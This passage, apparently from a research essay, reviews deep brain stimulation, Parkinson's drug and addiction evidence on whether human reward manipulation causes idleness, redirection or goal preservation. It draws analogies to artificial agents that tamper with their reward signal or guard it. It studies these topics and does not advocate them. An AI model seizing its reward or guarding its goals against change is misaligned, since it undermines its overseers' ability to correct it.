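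Robinson and Berridge doubt that avoiding withdrawal is the main problem in addiction, though they agree that many people take drugs for that reason. If withdrawal were the main problem, getting through it would cure people, but many relapse months or years later. Some drugs that cause strong addictions cause only mild withdrawal. A study of cocaine users found modest and fairly brief symptoms, with no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. Even activity in the stress chemical system doesn't always mean distress. In some experiments, rats worked harder for rewards when researchers stimulated this system, and they sought the stimulation out.

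These are good arguments that distress isn't necessary for addiction, but they are weaker when applied to a particular person, who may well be escaping distress today and relapse because of a cue next year. Redish cites evidence that the emotional crash after a dose helps drive further use. The two accounts can also be combined. Lucas, Mokri and their co-authors (2009) added a reward threshold to Redish's model. The threshold rises with long exposure to the drug, so a drug user's brain becomes less sensitive to reward while still overvaluing the drug.

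The woman with the dial could fit any of these accounts. A growing opposing reaction would explain her anxiety attacks, but her chronic pain gave her a separate reason to turn the current back on. It would help to know whether the attacks came mostly when the current was off. If she was just as anxious with it on, escape from anxiety would not explain well why she kept stimulating herself.

### Pressing a button and judging it worth pressing

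How hard an animal works for a reward may not predict what it will choose. Redish describes tests in which the number of lever presses required for each successive dose of cocaine doubles, from one to two, four, eight and eventually about a thousand. Rats will press more times for cocaine in such tests than for saccharin. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats a choice between cocaine and saccharin levers, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish thinks the most likely explanation is that the two tests engage different decision systems, one that repeats well-practised actions and one that compares outcomes.

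*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) models how one person could hold both valuations at once. Decisions in the model run from abstract plans down to detailed movements, and the drug adds a surplus each time value passes down a level. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 10 and leads to a punishment of 16, so its value on considered judgement is −6. If each step down adds 3, its value three levels below is +3. The person will truthfully say that the drug is bad for her, but her habits will still lead her to it. Because the surplus is added at each level, learning eventually settles, and Keramati and Gutkin say their model also accounts for blocking with drugs.

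Habit can't fully explain addiction, since people with addictions often show great ingenuity in finding money and a supplier. Robinson and Berridge instead describe a motivational compulsion, an urge that a person can resist at some moments but not at every one. Someone who resists 99 urges out of 100 on average has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. It would be odd to infer from one lapse that she judged the drug worth it, and to ignore the 99 times she resisted.

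Compulsive pressing is therefore weak support for the prediction that an agent will take over its reward and become idle. That prediction assumes the agent prefers the reward to everything it gives up, but a patient might reach the same state with little pleasure because the current had inflated her wanting or corrupted what she had learned. An artificial agent could fail in this way if tampering affected its prediction errors, but not if it only raised its reward r and kept estimating values accurately.

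Cases of redirection are ambiguous in the same way. Some Parkinson's patients crave more of their dopamine medicine than doctors prescribe without liking it any more than other patients do, and a patient who develops a passion for gambling need not have compared it with her old life and found it better. The strength of the urge matters for goal preservation. A patient who feels a strong urge to press and still spends the day at work has shown that her goals can withstand it. A patient who rarely presses because the current does nothing for her has also kept her goals, but her case doesn't show whether they could withstand a strong urge.

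The distinction also explains how the woman with the dial could ask for limits and then demand the stimulator back. Her considered desires could have stayed much the same while her urge to use the stimulator grew.

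## Patients whose doctors controlled the level of stimulation

A patient who can't turn up her own current has to ask her doctor for more, and she often has hours or days to think before asking. Her request is therefore less likely than a button press to come from a momentary urge. Byrnes and Gao expect a taste of strong reward to change what a person wants. If they are right, patients who have felt a very pleasant setting should ask to have it back.

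### A request to be a little happier

In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published the case of a 33-year-old German man with severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an illness of intrusive thoughts and repetitive acts. Surgeons had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens a few years earlier, and the stimulation had worked fairly well. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports the results.

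| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 | Not much happened |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | Slightly better |
| 3 volts | About normal | About normal | Doctor and patient agreed on this setting |
| 4 volts | 10 | None | A huge smile; "like being high on drugs" |
| 5 volts | Ecstatic, almost out of control | 7 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" |

The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He felt fine, but he thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that good events should still be able to lift the man's mood. The man gave in and went home with the stimulator set to 3 volts. He soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

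His symptoms were under control and his anxiety was about normal, so he wasn't asking for relief. That makes his request fairly good evidence that briefly experiencing reward can change what someone asks for. The request was also modest. A reward-maximising agent that had felt 4 volts would have insisted on 4 volts, whereas he accepted 3 while the feeling was still fresh and later asked for only a little more. He may have been bargaining. He may also have wanted to be happier for years and learned only that day that a doctor could arrange it, in which case his values hadn't changed. Asking him before the test how happy he wanted to be would have helped distinguish these explanations.

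### Whose request it is

Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a young woman treated by the Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys. Stimulation had not reduced her compulsions, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she begged Denys to keep it there. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, "not to make you happy", and turned the device off.

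She can't have been asking for relief from her compulsions, because the stimulation hadn't relieved them. She may have wanted relief from misery, though, which wouldn't require new values. It is harder to tell whether the request was her own, because the current was affecting her brain when she made it. Schermer thinks it could have been, following philosophers who hold that a changed outlook belongs to a person if she understands what caused it and, looking back, approves of it. But Schermer argues that a doctor isn't obliged to grant a request just because a competent patient makes it. She also doubts that a cheerful mood would have improved the woman's life much if her compulsions still kept her from work and friendships, though she accepts that artificial happiness may sometimes be better than realistic misery.

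Other philosophers would require the patient to approve of the change before it happens. A current-goal agent would apply the same test, whereas a hedonistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would use approval in hindsight. Approval in hindsight is too easy a test for our purposes, because any stimulation strong enough to make a patient love her new outlook would pass it. But approval in advance can be too strict, because someone who has been ill for twenty years may have little idea what she would want if she were well.

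With tablets, a patient often decides whether to take the next dose after the last one has partly worn off. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, point out that a DBS patient normally makes such decisions while the current is on. Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose using doctors' ability to switch the current off to find out what patients authentically prefer.

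However, switching the stimulation off doesn't return patients to how they were before surgery. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) report that some patients whose symptoms had never improved still felt worse with the current off than they had before treatment. Such a patient might plead for the current just to escape that state. Her request would be much harder to dismiss if she had written it down before the operation and then repeated it with the current both on and off.

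### Chasing the first good feeling

Strong stimulation can cause hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy short of full mania, which can start and stop with the current. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient who became ecstatic as soon as clinicians activated another electrode contact on the left side of his brain. He paced the room and swung his arms as if conducting an orchestra. His score on a scale of negative mood fell from 51 to −4, then returned to 46 when the clinicians restored the old settings. This timing fits the idea that stimulation creates an artificial pull better than the idea that it acts as a teaching signal.

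De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD who had stimulators in the nucleus accumbens. Seven had been hypomanic for about two days after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of them enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found it "a bit too much". The researchers had picked interviewees for the variety of their experiences, so seven in 18 is not a reliable rate. But the interviews include people who disliked the high, who are easy to miss in a collection of striking cases. In *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, a patient with depression recalls being unable to stop talking after one adjustment and finding it "very frightening".

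The closest case to a patient reorganising his life around getting a good feeling back comes from *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Kahn, Sutton and colleagues, 2021), which followed five patients in Colorado. In the first week of stimulation, one man's OCD score fell from about 33 to 9 and his mood improved sharply, but by the second week the score was back up to 24. He was disappointed for several months and kept hoping that his psychiatrist would bring the feelings back. Kahn and colleagues warn that patients may "chase" a first good feeling like this, and the psychiatrist now raises the current very gradually to avoid producing one.

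This man had lost most of his relief from OCD as well as his good mood, so anyone in his place would have wanted that week back. Trying to get it back didn't take over his life either. After more adjustments and a low dose of another drug, his score fell to 11, and he was thriving in a graduate course in architectural design.

Another man in the group could switch between two settings that his psychiatrist had programmed. The one that worked better for his OCD had earlier made him hypomanic and could still make him irritable. He switched to the less effective one before driving, because he knew he was more easily irritated at the wheel. He gave up some benefit for something else he cared about, which is weak evidence of goal preservation. The evidence would be stronger if the setting he gave up had felt blissful. A later patient of the same team repeatedly turned her stimulator off and on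 in response to her obsessions, so her illness explains this better than reward does.

### Relieving pain or restoring desire

Doctors who treat depression with DBS disagree about whether to stimulate the reward circuit at all. The neurologist Helen Mayberg stimulates the subcallosal cingulate, a region low in the front of the brain that is active when people are sad. Nautilus describes her first operation, in 2003. The patient felt nothing from the lowest contact, even at 9 volts. At 6 volts on the next contact, half a millimetre higher, she felt a sudden great calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The calm vanished when the current stopped. Mayberg's patients then improve gradually over months, without euphoria. She describes her work as bringing them "from minus 10 to 0", and Science News' *The science behind deep brain stimulation for depression* compares it to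 releasing a parking brake. One patient with a past alcohol problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that this would not happen.

The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer believes the central symptom of depression is the loss of pleasure. To restore desire, he and the surgeon Volker Coenen stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, the tract that carries dopamine axons to the accumbens. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* reports that six of the seven patients in their first study responded within a week, and four had recovered fully when observation ended after 12 to 33 weeks. In an earlier study by Bewernick (2010), accumbens stimulation helped five of ten patients, and the patients also took part in more activities they enjoyed.

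Mayberg predicts that doctors who stimulate the reward system will end up with people "who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer replies that he has never seen hypomania in patients with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle. He says that when his team turns the current up too high, the worst reaction is a tingling feeling, like having had too much coffee.

*Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Intractable Depression* (Ramasubbu, Lang and Kiss, 2018) compiles side effects reported in studies of each stimulation target. The review gives the highest rate of hypomania below as 267%, evidently a misprint for 26.7%.

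| Target | Patients | Hypomania |
|---|---|---|
| Subcallosal cingulate | 90 in the largest study | None listed |
| Medial forebrain bundle | 11 in two studies | None listed |
| Nucleus accumbens | 10 | 20% |
| Internal capsule, next to the accumbens | 25 | 12%, including mania |
| Ventral capsule and ventral striatum, open study | 15 | 13% |
| Ventral capsule and ventral striatum, controlled trial | 30 | 27%, including mania |

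These figures fit Schlaepfer's experience, but 11 patients are too few to settle the argument. Even if the true rate were nearly a quarter, a group that small would have about a one in twenty chance of including no cases. High currents at this target also caused blurred vision or squinting in every patient in the first study, which may have stopped doctors from reaching the levels at which patients would have felt euphoric.

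### When the current does very little

In the largest controlled trial in the review by Ramasubbu and colleagues, 60 people received stimulation at Mayberg's target and 30 received a sham, with electrodes but no current. After six months, 20% of the stimulated group and 17% of the sham group had responded, which usually means that their depression scores had fallen by at least half. In a trial of stimulation at the ventral capsule and ventral striatum in 30 people, 20% of the stimulated group and 14% of the sham group had responded after four months.

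So it would mean little if hardly any of these patients asked for more current. The results look better with longer follow-up. About half of the patients in the larger trial had responded after two years, though by then everyone knew the current was on. In a Dutch trial of 25 patients that Kahn and colleagues cite, symptoms returned when the researchers stopped the stimulation.

The evidence was still mixed in 2025 and 2026. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025), in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, count half of 275 patients as long-term responders, but note that no regulator has approved the treatment. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* mentions a small randomised trial with a positive result for a target in the dopamine system. Larger trials of both approaches are under way. TRANSCEND, which compares stimulation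 of Mayberg's target with sham stimulation, is due to enrol 100 people, according to *Abbott Launches Clinical Study for New Depression Treatment*. CenterWatch's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)* listed it as still recruiting in June 2026. A European trial, FORESEE III, is testing stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle. If both teams recorded every time a patient asked for more current, and how the current felt, they could test Mayberg's prediction directly.

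### Stimulators that adjust themselves

In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University announced results from DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop system for depression. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients responded and five went into remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. The trial had no control group. In an earlier small open study at Mayberg's target, seven of eight patients had responded after six months, but the controlled trial at the same target found almost no advantage over the sham.

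A closed-loop device adjusts stimulation without a request from the patient, so somebody has to decide in advance which brain activity counts as too low or too high. A patient's good mood may be counted as too high. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, interviewed 23 researchers who mostly work on such devices. One imagined a patient having a wonderful weekend at a family wedding, only for the device to mistake her happiness for hypomania and leave her depressed again. Another thought it wise to keep patients from adjusting stimulation of the reward system because of the "potential for self-abuse". The case of the woman with the dial makes this worry easy to understand.

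A third researcher, who had movement problems in mind, suggested that the device could warn the patient before turning itself down and let her override it. In a stimulator for mood, the same feature would produce a useful record of when patients chose to prolong a high. The record would distinguish a patient who let the device end most of her highs, and overrode it only on special occasions such as weddings, from one who overrode it every time.

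### Old projects and new ones

Most of the people de Haan and colleagues interviewed became more interested in the world, and most of those went back to what had interested them before OCD took over their lives. One man, who had always regretted that his illness kept him from university, arranged to go twenty years late. Two people's interests changed. One joined a walking club although she had disliked walks, and the other, who had done a lot of sport, gave it up. Some of Kahn's patients combined old and new interests. A man who had feared that objects were watching him play video games could enjoy the games again, went back to his racquetball league and took a drawing class. Another had spent so much time on compulsions that he struggled to fill his days without them, and he became a history teacher.

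In the best-known case of a new interest, a patient of Mariska Mantione and colleagues came to love Johnny Cash's music after stimulation of his nucleus accumbens. This is a very small redirection, since he could listen to the music often and still keep all his other goals.

The patients mostly pursued their old interests, as one would expect, since continuous current doesn't reinforce any particular new activity. They show that someone can live for years with stimulation of the reward circuit and still care about university or racquetball, though most of them never controlled the stimulation themselves.

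Recovery could also feel strange. One woman whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed cared less about people and things than before, and regretted it. A man called himself "Adrian 1" before the operation and "Adrian 2" after it, and said the change had been very hard on his wife. Others felt they had got themselves back, including a patient in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* who says, "I am back again". Goddard, Viaña and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease about feeling estranged from themselves after DBS, and linked the feeling partly to the patients' state before surgery.

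### Whether the current or the recovery changed them

Frederic Gilbert and his co-authors argue that ethicists have written far too confidently about DBS changing people's personalities. As Pugh and colleagues recount, Gilbert's group found that only 12.5% of first-hand studies offered significant evidence linking DBS to changes in personality, identity or sense of self. None of the eight studies that investigated such changes had a control group. A patient might seem different because the stimulation had changed her, or because she was no longer ill and her family had not yet adjusted.

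Pugh and colleagues agree that such changes seem fairly rare, but they doubt that the controlled trials Gilbert's group wants could identify the cause. If a patient's personality changed without relief from symptoms, and changed back when the current stopped, the current would be the likely cause. But relief and personality change usually come together, and switching off the current removes both. Researchers would then need a comparison group that had recovered just as much without DBS, which would be hard to find because doctors mostly offer DBS to people whom nothing else has helped.

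Pugh and colleagues add that the cause of a patient's change matters little ethically, since the patient needs attention either way. But the cause matters a great deal for predictions about agents. A woman who joins a walking club because she no longer spends all day washing her hands may be doing what she would have done years ago if she had been healthy. If the current itself made walking rewarding, then it changed what she wanted to do.

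Denys's happy patient is unusually informative because her mood improved while her compulsions stayed the same, so recovery from OCD can't explain the change. But Denys turned the device off, so nobody found out whether she would have returned to her old plans, taken up new ones, or just enjoyed the feeling.

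## Parkinson's patients whose drugs changed what they wanted

Denys's patient felt her new mood only briefly, whereas many people with Parkinson's disease spend years taking daily drugs that act on the reward circuit. Doctors prescribe these drugs for slowness, stiffness and tremor, but some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex so much that it harms them. Doctors call these behaviours impulse-control disorders. Because researchers have followed large groups of patients on these drugs, they can roughly estimate how often redirection occurs, which they cannot do for self-stimulation.

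### How a steady drug can change what a person pursues

In Parkinson's disease the dorsal striatum, which helps to control movement, loses much of its dopamine, while the nucleus accumbens keeps more. A dose that is right for movement may therefore be too high for the accumbens. This is called the "dopamine overdose" hypothesis. Unlike levodopa, dopamine agonists act directly on receptors, and they favour the D2 and D3 types, which are plentiful in the reward circuit (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*).

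A dopamine agonist may change how a patient learns from wins and losses by masking the dip in dopamine after a loss, though, like continuous DBS, it doesn't reward any particular act. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that patients on medication learn better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off medication learn better from bad outcomes. When young patients who had never taken a Parkinson's drug started an agonist, they became better at learning from reward and worse at learning from punishment.

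Suppose that a slot machine gives a win worth 1 on 40% of plays and a loss of 1 on the other 60%. A person who learns equally from both will come to value a play at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and will stop. If a drug halves the effect of bad surprises, the value V settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.4 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 + V)

This gives V = 1/7, or about 0.14. The machine takes as much money as before, but the patient now finds it attractive. A walk that reliably gives 0.1 now ranks below the machine. The walk keeps its old value because it brings no bad surprises for the drug to hide.

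This can't be the whole explanation, because eating and sex involve fewer obvious losses than gambling. The drugs may also strengthen wanting directly, as incentive sensitisation predicts. Brain scans support this, since patients with these disorders release more dopamine in the ventral striatum when they see reward cues.

How the drug reaches the brain seems to matter too. Scanferla and Djamshidian report fewer disorders with skin patches than with tablets. In one six-month study, symptom scores fell by 64% in patients whose pumps delivered levodopa gel continuously into the intestine. If a high level of dopamine were itself the reward, one might expect a continuous supply to make symptoms worse. The pumps may not explain the whole improvement, though, because patients often change their other drugs when they get one. In another study, 27% of patients developed such behaviours while using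 a pump, and all of them had a psychiatric history.

### How common the new pursuits are

For the DOMINION study, *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (2010), Daniel Weintraub and co-authors interviewed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients*, the researchers picked patients at random during scheduled visits, and a manufacturer supported the work. The results below come from MDedge's report on a conference presentation, and the final paper gives different figures for gambling.

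| Current disorder | Patients taking an agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

If the agonist accounts for the whole difference, it caused a current disorder in about 10 of every 100 patients who took it, while 83 of every 100 had none of the four disorders. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found nearly the same rates in Luxembourg, with 15.4% of agonist users and 6.9% of other patients affected.

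Rates are much higher when researchers follow patients for years. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (2018), by Jean-Christophe Corvol and co-authors, followed 411 patients with yearly interviews. An estimated 46% of those who had no disorder at the start developed one within five years. The rate was 52% for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had. Only 55 of the 411 had never taken one, so the 12% could plausibly be anything from 5 to 30%. Higher doses and longer treatment raised the risk, while levodopa showed no strong association. Medical Xpress' *Half of those on Parkinson's drugs may develop impulse control problems* (2018) adds that the patients were fairly young, with an average age of 62, which may have made the disorders look more common than they are.

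Lifetime totals are higher than counts of current cases, but that explains only part of the variation. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) reports disorders in only 9 of 217 patients in Shanghai, where a specialist had to confirm each possible case. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* reports symptoms in 42 of 90 patients in southern Brazil, based on a screening questionnaire. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* reports that between 26.5 and 29.3% of patients in ICARUS, a large two-year study, were affected at any one time. For patients in Western clinics, a fair estimate is that between a sixth and a third have such a behaviour at a given time, and that perhaps half of agonist users have one at some point in five years.

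Most of these changes are partial. *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 patients in southern Sweden whose behaviour had changed during treatment. Most rated the effect on their health and family life as mild to moderate, and said their work and finances had barely suffered. These patients resemble the agent that gives up some of its evenings but keeps its job. At the other extreme, Scanferla and Djamshidian mention divorce, bankruptcy, prison and attempted suicide.

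Some of the new pursuits aren't obvious pleasures. Some patients give away money so recklessly that they endanger their own finances. One man was arrested for maiming and killing dozens of cats after he started taking the agonist ropinirole, and he stopped when he came off the drug. Nobody would have predicted this behavior from a list of ordinary rewards, though a single case can't show that the drug was responsible.

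### After the dose comes down

After patients stop taking an agonist, the new behaviour often lasts much longer than the few days expected if the drug produced only an immediate urge. Corvol's study followed 30 people with impulse control disorders who stopped their agonists, and half were free of the disorder after a year. An earlier analysis of similar data, *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017), found that these disorders remained common even when patients had cut their dose by more than half. The rate was clearly higher than in people who had never taken an agonist, except among patients who had stopped completely.

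Slow recovery is consistent with learning, but also with lasting sensitisation. Most of these patients presumably also still needed levodopa to move. Across studies, stopping the agonist brings relief to between 40 and 80% of patients. Stopping suddenly can cause a withdrawal syndrome and make movement worse, so a patient who resists a lower dose may fear stiffness rather than losing a new passion.

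### What patients notice and what they tell their doctors

A current-goal agent that saw a drug changing its goals would try to stop the change. Patients can do this only if they notice the change. In the Swedish survey, 72% knew that their treatment could cause such behaviours, and 56% had noticed a connection with their drugs. But only 49% had told their clinic, and staff had asked only 14%. Among 170 patients who had reported symptoms to a national register, 124 had hospital records that did not mention the problem.

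Caregivers don't always report more symptoms than patients do. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, gave the same questionnaires to 42 patients on dopamine agonists and to their caregivers, and found that patients did not consistently report less. In an earlier Swiss study of 64 pairs, caregivers reported more hypersexuality, compulsive medicine use and purposeless activity than patients did. *The Role of Self-Awareness and Cognitive Dysfunction in Parkinson’s Disease* compared 17 patients with an active impulse control disorder to 17 without one, and found that the first group was at least as self-aware as the second. All these samples are small, and people with very poor insight are less likely to volunteer for a study of their own behaviour.

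In Staubo's study, three patients' scores for sexual behaviour were above the cut-off for a disorder, but none of their caregivers' scores were. Staubo and colleagues speculate that people with severe problems may hide them out of shame or because they don't want to lose the drug. The second motive fits the guarding prediction, but shame is at least as likely an explanation when the secret is sexual, and fear of stiffness without the drug is a third. To separate these explanations, a doctor could promise a patient in advance that nothing he disclosed would affect his prescription.

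### Patients who take more than they need

Most patients with impulse-control disorders take their tablets as prescribed, but those with dopamine dysregulation syndrome pursue the medicine itself and take far more than their movement symptoms require. *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* (De la Casa-Fages and Grandas, 2011) lists the diagnostic criteria. Patients keep raising the dose, hoard drugs or seek extra supplies, and refuse to cut down even when the excess causes involuntary writhing. Their work or relationships suffer, reducing the dose makes them depressed, irritable and anxious, and the pattern lasts at least six months.

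They put the prevalence at 3 to 4% of patients at specialist centres, while Scanferla and Djamshidian give a range of 2.2 to 10.4%. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, 9.4% of patients reported compulsive use of their Parkinson's drugs, though these reports are not diagnoses. The risk is higher for men, for people who developed Parkinson's young, and for those with depressive symptoms, a history of substance abuse or a tendency to seek novelty. High doses and fast-acting drugs also raise the risk. One study found a higher risk among artists.

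The syndrome occurs mostly with levodopa and with injections of apomorphine, a short-acting agonist, although other agonists can cause it too. The speed of the drugs may explain this. An injection that works within minutes rewards the act of injecting, much as an immediate reward reinforces pressing a button, while a slow tablet is more likely to change how appealing other things are. Continuous infusions of apomorphine, which don't follow any act by the patient, seem to cause few impulse-control disorders.

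These patients control their own dose, within the limits of what they can obtain, so they come closer than other Parkinson's patients to an agent with access to its reward signal. Their hoarding is also a human example of guarding the supply, which is rare in the electrode cases. But they usually say they want to avoid the anxiety, low mood or fear that comes when a dose wears off, rather than to feel pleasure, unlike the man who enjoyed the morphine-like sensation from his stimulator. One 47-year-old woman took extra levodopa because she felt "empty of energy". A 59-year-old man kept injecting apomorphine for similar reasons even after surgery had improved his movement, and was still doing so four years later.

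High doses can also lead to punding, in which a patient spends hours sorting, collecting or dismantling objects for no purpose. *Managing impulse control behaviours in Parkinson’s* notes that the activity often relates to an old job or interest and may be soothing, and that patients become irritable or angry when someone interrupts. Yet many patients find it unrewarding, and they lose sleep and friends because of it. Estimates of its frequency range from 1.4% of patients in general to 14% of those on high doses of levodopa, and *Uric Acid and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease* reports 21% in a sample of 172.

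Punding fits none of the three outcomes well. A retired engineer who takes radios apart all night without mending any is not idle, but he hasn't adopted a new goal either. He may have lost an old goal but kept the actions that once served it. Someone who looked only at how busy he was would probably count him as a case of goal preservation.

### When the dopamine signal weakens

Some of the most useful evidence on idleness comes from patients whose drug doses were reduced. Stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus improves movement enough for doctors to cut doses, typically by 40 to 80%. Lhommée and co-authors (2012), in *Subthalamic stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, assessed patients before and after the operation and dose reduction. Before, 29 patients were in an overall appetitive mode (generally driven towards rewards) and 3 were apathetic. Afterwards, 2 were in the appetitive mode and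 13 were apathetic.

Patients became idle after their dopamine signal weakened and were driven and active when it was stronger, which is the reverse of the idle wirehead story. The apathetic patients resemble the rats that lost nearly all their dopamine and stopped pursuing food. An observer could easily mistake a patient who does nothing all day for someone who has all he wants, when he may be getting too little from his reward circuit.

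Apathy wasn't the usual result, however. Of the 29 patients who had been in the appetitive mode, at least 14 ended up neither apathetic nor still in that mode. That minimum assumes that all 13 apathetic patients and the 2 still in the appetitive mode came from the original 29. Evidently, many people can lose an excessive drive and keep an ordinary one.

A 45-year-old patient of De la Casa-Fages and Grandas went through both changes. In the months after surgery, he became hypersexual, drank large amounts of cola and took twice his prescribed dose of the agonist pramipexole because he felt he "needed" it. When his doctors tapered the drug, the hypersexuality and cola drinking stopped, but he became apathetic and began to overuse levodopa, possibly to get his motivation back.

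The apathy in Lhommée's study could have causes other than the drug cut. Doctors have reported apathy as an effect of the stimulation itself, and the disease's progression could also contribute. Brain scans of other patients suggest that those who became apathetic after surgery and agonist withdrawal had lost more of the dopamine supply to their reward circuit than those who did not, so the drugs may have been masking existing damage. But the drug cut is the better explanation for the fall in driven behaviour. A 12-month study comparing patients with and without surgery found no lasting difference in the severity of their impulse-control disorders, and lower drug doses accounted for most of the early improvement after surgery.

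Drive and apathy are not simply opposite ends of one scale. In the Swedish survey of patients with compulsive behaviours, 24 of the 43 also reported a lack of motivation. A man can be eager to gamble and indifferent to everything else, so whether he seems apathetic may depend on what he is doing when others see him.

The result is evidence against the broad idea that more activity in the reward circuit makes a person satisfied and inactive. But it doesn't refute the narrower prediction that an agent would become idle if it could set its reward to the maximum and leave it there, because an agonist doesn't let a patient do that. He still has to gamble, shop or eat to get the reward, and the drug makes him more inclined to do so.

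### Whether the drugs are to blame

Newly diagnosed Parkinson's patients who haven't yet taken any drugs show no more of the new behaviours than healthy people do, which suggests that the disease alone doesn't cause them. Doctors also prescribe agonists for pituitary tumours to people who don't have Parkinson's. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders in patients* combined 14 observational studies with 1,323 participants and found that exposure to agonists raised the odds of a disorder about 2.4-fold. The link was clear for hypersexuality and punding but not for gambling or shopping. Each study was small and may have missed an effect on gambling, or Parkinson's may make people more vulnerable to that change.

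Personality is harder to rule out. In a Spanish cohort of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports that those with disorders were more likely to have had an impulsive personality or an earlier disorder before the illness. The Swedish patients, looking back, also rated most of their behaviours as mildly present before treatment. The drugs may therefore often enlarge an interest that a person already had. That would redirect the agent less than a wholly new goal would, and the agent's earlier goals would partly predict the change. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, argue that impulsivity makes the disorders more severe but doesn't cause them. Doctors also tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are already more prone to these disorders, so comparing patients who take agonists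 with those who don't somewhat exaggerates the drugs' effect. The effect of dose, the gradual recovery after stopping and the evidence from pituitary patients together make it very unlikely that this bias accounts for the whole effect.

Redirection is probably detected more often than idleness, which distorts how common each appears. A spouse will eventually notice missing savings, and some doctors ask patients on agonists about gambling because the risk is now known. Apathy is easier to mistake for tiredness, depression or the disease itself, and *Unawareness of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* reports that patients with poorer planning and self-control may not recognise it in themselves. Surveys that rely on patients' own answers may therefore undercount those who have become idle, including any who became idle on a high dose.

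## How often addictive drugs displace a person's other goals

People who buy heroin or cocaine are closer than Parkinson's patients to an agent that can raise its own reward signal. They choose their own dose and take it for how it makes them feel, whereas a doctor chooses the Parkinson's dose to help the patient move. Drug users also far outnumber Parkinson's patients. According to DB Recovery Resources' *2025 National Survey on Drug Use* (2026), 44.6 million Americans aged 12 or over (15.3%) had a substance use disorder in 2025. With this many cases, researchers can estimate what share of people who try a strong reward lose control of it.

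The surveys measure dependence, though, and a person can be dependent on a drug without giving up much for it. Heyman (2013) explains in *Quitting Drugs* that the standard criteria counted a person as dependent if she showed at least three of seven signs within a year. The signs include tolerance, withdrawal, taking more than intended, and failing to stop after vowing to. A smoker can show all four without ever missing a day of work. We should therefore treat dependence rates as a rough upper limit on how often a drug displaces someone's other goals.

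### From first use to dependence

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), a study led by Catalina Lopez-Quintero, used interviews in the United States with 28,907 people who had drunk alcohol, 15,918 who had used nicotine, 7,389 who had used cannabis and 2,259 who had used cocaine. Drug Policy Facts quotes its figures for the first ten years of use.

| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life | Years until half of the cases had appeared |
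|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 |

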